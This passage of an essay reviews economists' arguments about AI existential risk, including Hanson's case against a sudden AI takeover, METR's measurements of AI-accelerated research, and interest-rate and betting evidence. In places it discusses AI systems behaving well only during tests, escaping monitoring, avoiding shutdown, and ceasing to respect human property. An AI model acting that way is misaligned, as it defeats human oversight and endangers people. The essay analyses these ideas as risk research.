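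The two standpoints lead to nearly the same calculation with a different number in it. In an earlier timing model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes, the price of waiting is the yearly chance that something else destroys civilization, not the yearly chance that a given person dies. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent, and that the risk from launching AI starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a fixed proportion each year. With Bostrom's figures for mortality, the best waiting times are roughly as follows:

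| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Wait if only the lives of existing people count | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 170 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |

The 0.1 percent is an illustration, and a larger danger from pandemics or nuclear war would shorten the waits in the last column. Few people would accept either column in full. Most care about their grandchildren but give less weight to a person born in 10,000 years than to their neighbors. On the forum LessWrong, one defender of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats concern for existing people as one part of a more plausible view. The commenter adds that people's hopes for their children favor a longer wait, while hopes for their parents favor a shorter one.

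Jones's model seems to contradict this, because it counts future people but their number doesn't change the answer. Any growth his society declines is lost forever, so more future people would mean more victims of extinction but also more people left poorer by caution, and the two effects cancel. If society could pause and get the same growth later at lower risk, future people would lose little from the pause. Houlden's extension of the model, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), allows for safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

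### Whether delay lowers the risk

All these waiting times assume that delay makes AI safer, and it may not. Andreessen doubts it because of China. In the June essay he calls a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all, and a pause that applied only to American companies might let Chinese ones take the lead. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more general reason for speed in a 2020 paper on existential risk and growth, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In his model, the danger of extinction rises with consumption and falls with the effort people put into safety. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on protection. Humanity may therefore be passing through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to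 spend much on safety. Faster growth can make each year of this period more dangerous and still reduce the total risk if it makes the period short enough. For example, a yearly risk of 0.2 percent over 200 years gives a 33 percent chance of extinction, while a yearly risk of 0.3 percent over 100 years gives a 26 percent chance.

This is a good argument about dangers that last as long as the perilous period does, such as nuclear war. Misalignment looks more like a one-time danger in building the first systems that people could not stop. Building them sooner does not reduce that danger, and it leaves less time to prepare. The model also depends on rich societies choosing to spend on safety. Andreessen's manifesto lists "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology, even though growth is supposed to make us safe by paying for risk management.

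Spending on safety may be an alternative to delay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists his newer paper on how much to spend to reduce AI's existential risk. His earlier figures suggest that the amount is large. Americans' choices imply that they value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption, counting only people now alive.

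The cost of delay also depends on what governments delay. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and infrastructure. If so, patients are dying partly because hospitals cannot use AI that already exists, and a more powerful model would face the same barriers. Governments could approve medical uses faster while slowing the few projects most likely to produce a system that nobody can control. That would save many of the lives Andreessen has in mind. It would not save people whose survival depends on discoveries only a much more powerful AI could make, so the choice that Jones and Bostrom describe remains for them.

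### Financial interest

Andreessen's firm has a multibillion-dollar portfolio and profits when AI companies grow. He ends the June essay by saying that he and the firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can. He also dismisses safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers" and casts supporters of regulation as naive "Baptists" or self-interested "bootleggers". If safety researchers' salaries are a reason to distrust them, the same reasoning applies to Andreessen's investments.

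In both cases, a financial interest is a reason to check what the person says, especially when outsiders can't see the evidence, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong. Andreessen's two texts rely on public facts and general reasoning that anyone can examine, and the objections to them would be just as good if he had no money in AI. Financial interest also doesn't reliably predict opinion. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from the venture capital firm Point Nine, takes the danger seriously and criticizes Andreessen for attacking his opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments.

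An investor would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so he has a strong reason to avoid one. But he would collect an unusually large share of the profits while bearing only a tiny share of the total loss. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. In Jones's model, by contrast, the very rich have less reason to gamble. If the curvature of utility is 2 or more, Andreessen would gain less from extra consumption than almost any of his readers, while having just as much to lose.

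## Robin Hanson's case against sudden takeoff

The calculations by Jones and Bostrom take the danger from AI as given. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued in more detail than any other skeptic that the danger people describe most often, a sudden takeover by one AI system, is very unlikely.

Hanson began making this case in late 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both then wrote. Yudkowsky feared a "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to warp whatever values people had tried to give the system. He also thought that keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way for it to get what it ended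 up wanting. The reviewer finds roughly the same story in the first two thirds of the book.

### How large a lead would have to be

Hanson agrees that growth could become extremely fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a reader who remained worried, quotes his forecast that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months. It now doubles about every 15 years. He bases this forecast on earlier jumps in growth. He estimates that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years and the farming economy every 1,000, so farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 67 times. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

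The debate was about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world before others could respond. Suppose a leader and a follower both double their ability every *D* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

so the importance of a lead depends on how long it is compared with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
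|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.004 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 week | 20 times | 67 million times |

A small project that starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity would also need 20 doublings to match everyone else, even if they stopped growing. At two months per doubling, that takes more than three years. Foom therefore requires a doubling time of days or weeks, or a very long lead that nobody notices or copies. Hanson gives several reasons to expect neither.

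### Small innovations and self-improvement

Hanson argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he cites a record of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Performance rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. If intelligence is a large collection of mostly specialized tools, no single discovery will improve all of it at once.

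An early surprise is much more likely if progress is lumpy. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance of getting it in the next decade is about 5 percent. If it depends on four discoveries in a row, each taking 50 years on average, the chance of making all four in a decade is about 1 in 18,000. Hanson therefore thought it safe to leave most of the work on AI risk until later. But these odds depend on the 200-year estimate. He conceded in the interview that people who don't know how much work remains could still be surprised, though he thought experienced researchers could tell that AI was not close.

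Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have been to the moon. He concluded that modest changes to a general mechanism can produce an enormous gain in ability. Hanson thinks the crucial change was that humans became better at copying each other, which let innovations accumulate as culture. People had brains like ours for a very long time before anyone farmed, which fits Hanson's account better than the idea that a better brain is enough by itself.

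Yudkowsky also argued that small improvements can have sudden effects when they cross a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 new ones on average, but grows about 20,000-fold in 10,000 generations if each triggers 1.001. An AI system that designs better AI systems might cross a similar threshold, whereas better tools have never let scientists redesign their own brains. Hanson replied that the world economy has always improved itself, since people use tools to make better tools, yet its growth has been steady for long periods.

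Self-improvement can also accelerate without becoming sudden. Suppose a system takes a year to double its ability. If each further doubling takes half as long as the last, the times add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and in theory its ability becomes infinite by then. If each takes 90 percent as long, the times add up to ten years, and after five years a doubling still takes six months. The dispute is largely about how long each doubling takes relative to the last, and we can't infer that ratio for AI from locomotives or brains.

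### Why others might keep up

Hanson expects advances to spread among firms. In a 2008 post he imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He argued that an investor should ask why the company's improvements will not run out, as they usually do, and why it would do better alone than by trading with everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to improve itself might need very little from outside. He added that what it learned might be useless to an AI with a different design, so rivals could not simply copy it.

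Hanson points to large firms as superhuman agents that already exist. A company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. Companies pursue goals, try to improve themselves and sometimes break the law, yet none has taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a company still does its thinking in human brains, which nobody can copy, speed up or rewrite. A company that needs a thousand more excellent engineers has to find them, while a company with AI engineers could copy its best one a thousand times if it had enough computers. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, though copying would help every company that had such an AI, not just one.

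Hanson's last reason is that the gains from earlier jumps in growth spread beyond the groups that started them. Britain industrialized first, but by 1914 the United States and Germany were both producing more manufactured goods. Yudkowsky pointed instead to an earlier jump, in which our ancestors became far more capable than other apes and the other apes gained nothing. A group can also suffer badly from another's lead long before that lead amounts to foom. Britain's head start was temporary, but it was enough to force China to open its ports in the 1840s.

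### Changing values and the protection of law

Hanson returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay in Quillette, he put the probability of foom at much less than 1 percent because it requires too many unusual things at once. One project would have to make a very large advance that improved almost every kind of ability, and keep it secret for a long time. The system would have to become an agent, its goals would have to change radically, and its owners would have to miss the change even though they were testing and monitoring a valuable product.

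Not all of these conditions are necessary. A system could be misaligned from the start, in which case its goals would not need to change. It might also behave well only during tests. Hanson notes that people do this too, which is why employers watch for deception and test in unusual situations. These checks work when the testers can understand what they find, but they are less reassuring if the system is much more capable than the testers.

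Some people fear a slower change, in which AIs gradually acquire different values and come to run the world. Hanson replies that this happens with every generation. People in the Middle Ages would have found many modern values appalling, and we may feel the same about our descendants' values. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing this fear to old fears that immigrants or the young would overturn a society's traditions. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that people who fear unaligned AIs much more than unaligned humans can say little about why. He regards AIs as a kind of descendant, which makes the change easier for him to accept.

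There are some fairly good explanations, however. Children inherit genes from their parents and grow up among them. They need the same air and food, and they expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the old. None of this has to be true of an AI. Hanson has also become more worried about human values. By 2024 he was warning that modern cultures are drifting in harmful directions, citing falling birth rates. If ordinary drift can be harmful, AI could be harmful even if it only brought more of the same.

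In 2009 Hanson advised people to care less about whether robots would share their values than about whether robots would obey the law and make good trading partners. He also finds reassurance in the economics of management. A manager who controls a company can take more of its wealth than the pay needed to keep him, and economists call the excess a "rent". In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson treats control of future AI-run ventures as a version of this problem, which owners can reduce as they gain experience. He told AI Impacts that economists who study such problems have not found that smarter agents make them worse.

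But that literature is about human managers, who can go to prison and are only a little smarter than the people watching them. Institutions may protect the weak only while the strong need their help. Once AIs do all the work and control the weapons, they might have no reason to keep respecting human property.

Hanson replies that AIs trading with each other would still need the institutions, even if they no longer needed humans. Young workers could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but this would threaten the rules that protect everyone's savings. AIs would also gain little from theft. If humans owned 1 percent of an economy that doubled every three months, the AIs could gain as much by waiting a day and a half for the economy to grow.

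This argument is good for money but weaker for land and air. An economy that doubled every three months for ten years would grow about a trillion-fold, so it would soon run short of space and energy on Earth. Keeping the planet fit for humans could then cost AIs far more than 1 percent of their wealth. The strong can also deny a group the law's protection while keeping that protection for themselves. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The government expelled most of the Cherokee within a few years anyway, and the settlers who took their land still had secure property rights among themselves.

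Hanson's argument is most convincing if humans and AIs share one legal system and their property is too intertwined to separate easily. British landowners kept their estates while industrialists overtook them, but the landowners also sat in Parliament and helped make the laws.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Hanson put the chance of AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while Shapira put it at about 50 percent.

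Hanson's low figure comes partly from multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions. If each had even odds and they were independent, the probability that all seven hold would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they are not independent. For example, an AI that has become vastly more capable and has misaligned goals is much more likely to escape monitoring. If two of the assumptions have even odds, and each of the other five is 90 percent likely when those two are true, the probability that all seven hold is about 15 percent. The multiplication also covers only one route to catastrophe, and people could lose control of AI gradually without any foom.

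They disagreed most deeply about what intelligence is. Shapira thinks of it as one general power to find actions that achieve a goal, and sees human brains as a crude first version of it. Hanson thinks human power comes mainly from societies that collect and spread innovations, so he doubts that one mind could outpace a whole civilization. Shapira answered that copies of an AI could share a discovery almost instantly, removing the delay that Hanson considers so important.

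Shapira cited AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Chess is unusually well suited to this method because a program can play millions of games without touching the physical world. Language models learned mostly from human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on culture would suggest. But one model can absorb far more of that culture than any person can, and companies can run many copies of the model.

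They also disagreed about warning signs. Hanson watches how much human work machines have replaced and would become more worried if the trend sped up sharply. Shapira compared this to a species of tiger noticing the Industrial Revolution. By the time the tigers could see factories, they could not evolve fast enough to survive. People can adapt much faster than tigers, but governments still take time to act. If the economy began doubling every two months, it would grow about 260,000-fold during the three years that a major law might take to pass. Economic data would be a useful warning only if the change showed up well before growth became that fast.

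### What has happened since 2019

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this partly on an informal survey from 2012, in which he asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

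His estimate now looks far too long. The acceleration that his respondents did not see has arrived, but it explains only part of the error, because doubling the rate would still leave a century or two. He probably erred more in assuming that each field would have to make its own slow progress toward human ability. One general method, training large networks on huge amounts of data, has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a collection of specialized tools.

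Progress has also been lumpier than Hanson's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The research group's best explanation was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a single change of method was both large and broad, which Hanson considered rare.

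But it did not stay secret for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one, free to download, in January 2025. The leading American labs now release models of similar ability within months or even weeks of one another. This strongly supports Hanson's claim that advances spread. It also counts against the picture, common in the early debate, of a small team with a brilliant design that nobody else knows about.

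The best evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR spent about eleven weeks on the work and accepted no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

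Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

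This weakens Hanson's comparison with firms that improve slowly. An AI company is now using its product to improve that same product, much as UberTool planned to, and the effect is large enough for outsiders to measure. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the speedup is not explained by faster growth in training compute (the computation used to train models). METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

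But this is far slower than foom, since at 1.9 times the old rate, ten years of progress would still take a little over five. METR's figures also can't show whether AI progress will keep speeding itself up, which depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where an AI can easily check its own work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. If many important skills have no quick test of success, progress in those areas may still require the long series of small improvements Hanson describes.

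The figures do not clearly show one company pulling away, either. When METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. The difference could mean that Anthropic's lead is growing, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Secrecy is a better reason to doubt that rivals will always keep up. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its methods would spread if others saw them, as Hanson would expect, but it can also hide them for a while. A few months of secrecy matters little at today's pace, but it would matter much more if AI's ability began to double every week.

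Even the economic indicators that Hanson prefers have begun to change. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to four. The companies' sales are still far below 1 percent of the world economy, whose growth has not sped up in the same way. This revenue growth also comes from trade with customers, unlike the isolated growth of a foom.

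Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and that prediction has roughly held. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hanson had advised waiting to work on the problem, by analogy with people in the year 1000, who could have done nothing useful about nuclear war. Researchers in 2026 have real systems to study, including some that help to build their successors, so his reason for waiting is much weaker than it was in 2019. He would hold developers liable for harm rather than halt their work, but liability depends on outsiders learning what went wrong.

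## Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan on uncertainty, markets and bets

Hanson's skepticism depends on forecasts of how AI will develop, and some of those forecasts have failed. Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, his fellow economists at George Mason University, argue for skepticism in other ways. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do, so no story about how it ends the world deserves much belief. Caplan bets money against people who tell such stories. Other economists have examined interest rates, which should rise if investors expect the world to end.

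### Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen set out his view on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual period, with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. AI is ending that period, and people who have known nothing else can hardly imagine what comes next. His argument runs roughly as follows:

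1. Nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than a new order that works, so people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic.
4. Nobody can choose to keep things as they are, because the stable period is ending with or without AI.
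5. AI offers immense benefits and may help against other existential risks. Americans also lead in it now, and waiting could hand the lead to China.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. But he advises against debating people worried about AI on their own terms, because he thinks a long argument built from new concepts creates an illusion of predictability.

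The third step describes a real bias, but his own example shows its limits. Someone in 1450 could have imagined religious wars more easily than modern physics. Printing helped cause both, so a disaster can be easy to imagine and still happen.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but this uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

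Alexander tried to find a better version of the argument. Cowen might mean that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, but that result depends on which precedents one chooses, as with Andreessen's appeal to past panics. He might also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance, but anyone can lengthen or shorten a list of outcomes by describing them in more or less detail.

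Extinction is also a less specific scenario than Cowen suggests. A doctor may expect an infection to kill a patient who has lost her immune system without knowing which infection it will be. Similarly, if the premises of the argument for AI catastrophe hold, many paths lead to extinction, and not knowing which one we will take is no reason to expect a better outcome.

A defender of Cowen can reply that Alexander leaves out the fourth step. Cowen only needs to show that going ahead with AI, even if it isn't safe, is better than the alternatives, which are dangerous too. Suppose other threats have a 20 percent chance of destroying civilization this century, and AI would halve that. The chance of survival is 80 percent without AI. With AI, it is 90 percent multiplied by the chance that AI does not destroy civilization, so AI improves the odds if its own risk is below about 11 percent. This is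 a much better argument than the one Alexander attacks, but it requires an estimate of the risk from AI, which Cowen says nobody can make. It also compares AI with no AI, when the practical question is often how fast to proceed.

Another defense is that long arguments deserve less confidence. If each step of a nine-part argument is 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is 39 percent likely, which is higher than Alexander's own estimate. At 70 percent per step, it is 4 percent likely. Cowen may be right that people worried about AI are too confident in each step, but showing this requires examining the steps.

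### The demand for a model

Cowen argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that people worried about AI catastrophe need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power to address a risk that is far from certain. He has asked them to publish formal models, as climate scientists do, so that critics can examine the assumptions.

A recent scare about the economy shows why he might want a model. In February 2026 a widely read essay predicted that AI would replace office workers, who would then stop spending, so demand would collapse even as output grew. Stocks fell at about the same time. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, objected that the income from that output has to go to someone. Building a model would have required accounting for that income.

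Several people have offered models of AI risk. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier steps hold, for a total probability of about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of simple decision problems, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown. The economist Joshua Gans published a model in 2018 that partly favors the skeptics. In it, an AI may refuse to build a more powerful successor because it would have the same trouble controlling it that humans have controlling AI.

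Cowen can fairly say that none of these is like a climate model, which researchers can check against a century of temperatures. Carlsmith's probabilities are judgments, Turner's agents are far simpler than real AI systems, and Jones's model of growth and extinction takes the yearly risk as given. But his demand for a model fits badly with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, no model could predict them either, so the lack of a good one is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

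### Brilliant AI and slow growth

In early 2025 Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 40 years that would make the economy about 22 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not explosive growth. Yet he thinks AI is powerful, and in April 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 model already amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.

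He expects slow growth because much of the economy consists of hospitals, schools and government offices, which change slowly no matter how good their software is. As AI makes other things cheaper, these slow sectors take up a larger share of what people spend. Suppose that making anything takes two stages, each using half of all labor. If AI takes over the first stage completely, the freed workers move to the second and output doubles. Better AI cannot raise output further as long as people do the second stage.

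But this alone does not produce Cowen's low figure. If AI took over half of all labor within 20 years, growth would rise by about 3.5 percentage points a year. Growth would rise by only half a point if AI took over about 18 percent of labor in 40 years, so Cowen's figure also depends on slow adoption. The bottleneck would disappear if machines learned to do the second stage too. Halperin thinks near-full automation could speed up growth enormously, though perhaps not for 20 years.

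In August 2026, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that by the end of 2033 American output per person will rise, within a year, to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and an ally bet $240,000 that it won't. At those odds both sides break even if the chance is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side could take the bet without thinking that explosive growth is likely.

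Slow economic growth would support Cowen's forecast, but it would not show that AI is safe, because a system that had escaped control could do harm whether or not people had adopted it.

### Interest rates under doom and explosive growth

If investors expected AI to transform the world or end it, they would have less reason to save. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore be high. Someone who lends a dollar gives up some enjoyment now for 1 + *r* dollars next year. The later money is worth less to her if she is impatient, if she may be dead by then, or if she will be richer and need it less. People lend until the interest just makes up for all this, which gives approximately

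*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Jones's model, and economists also use it as a measure of risk aversion. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What savers expect | *ρ* | *m* | *γg* | Real interest rate |
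|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% | 1% | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 1% | 0 | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, with a 10% yearly chance of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 13% |

Actual rates were far lower. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that the US 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or traders were badly wrong, in which case anyone who recognized the mistake could profit greatly from it.

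Rates have risen since then. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, which Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what explosive growth would imply. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.

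Explanations differ on how much of the rise comes from AI, but neither of the two here involves investors who fear extinction. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term American yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) instead blames government deficits, because yields hardly moved when investors sold AI stocks in November.

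### Whether markets can price extinction

Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against near-certain doom than against a moderate risk. If savers thought there was a 90 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year rate should be about 23 percentage points higher than otherwise. But a 20 percent chance spread over 30 years should add only about 0.7 points to the 30-year rate, and Alexander's 33 percent would add about 1.3. The rate rose by more than 0.7 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, and economists disagree about why. The effects of deficits, inflation and central bank policy could easily hide a change that small.

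Traders also have little reason to correct the price. Someone who expects a company to fail can bet against its shares and collect when it does, but nobody can collect after extinction. A trader who bets on rising interest rates profits only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money.

Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on whether real interest rates respond to existential risk, so they rely on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people had good medical reasons to change their plans, while bond traders have only an argument about AI that many of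 them have probably never considered.

Traders seem to respond to AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if news of progress made people expect explosive growth or doom. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

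In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The model cannot distinguish a lower chance of extinction from a lower chance of unlimited abundance, though it would be strange if good news about AI progress had reassured investors about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi explain in an earlier version that "doom" and unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices, because an extra dollar is worthless in both.

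Other economists doubt that AI must raise interest rates. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, built a model with different kinds of households in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that if AI creates much better things to buy, people may want to save more for them. These objections weaken the inference from low rates to slow growth. They do not apply to extinction, which would leave savers with nothing to buy, but interest rates were already weak evidence about extinction.

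### Caplan's bets

In 2017, Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that misaligned AI would not end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after a catastrophe. Yudkowsky can enjoy the money beforehand, while Caplan takes the risk that Yudkowsky won't be able to repay him.

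If both men valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, the bet would break even at a 50 percent chance of doom. If each year's wait makes money worth 3 percent less to them, the break-even chance falls to about 27 percent. Even this figure is weak evidence of what they believe, because the arrangement is really a loan at about 5.5 percent interest after inflation, and a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. Yudkowsky said he was trying to use Caplan's record of never having lost a public bet to help save the world.

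In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a similar arrangement with Greg Colbourn, in which he pays Colbourn $250 in return for $500 in 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, the break-even chance is higher, at about 44 percent. Caplan adds that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain. But someone who puts the chance at 30 percent will probably have to repay the loan, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about a few years of luxury. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who think markets underestimate AI could borrow to fund safety research.

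Caplan's record of winning bets is also weak evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, because no one would be alive to record that loss. His bets on what AI can do are more informative. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams, he bet Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of six exams by January 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 got an A on one, and Caplan went on to lose the bet.

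He still expects AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did. Caplan describes another wager in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output at any point by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet breaks even if Karnofsky has about a 17 percent chance of winning. Output would have to grow about 7 percent a year to quadruple in time, so Caplan could win even if he was badly wrong about exams. Unlike his bet with Yudkowsky, this one also covers disasters short of extinction.

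### Underestimating capability and underestimating danger

Caplan was one of many people who expected too little of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

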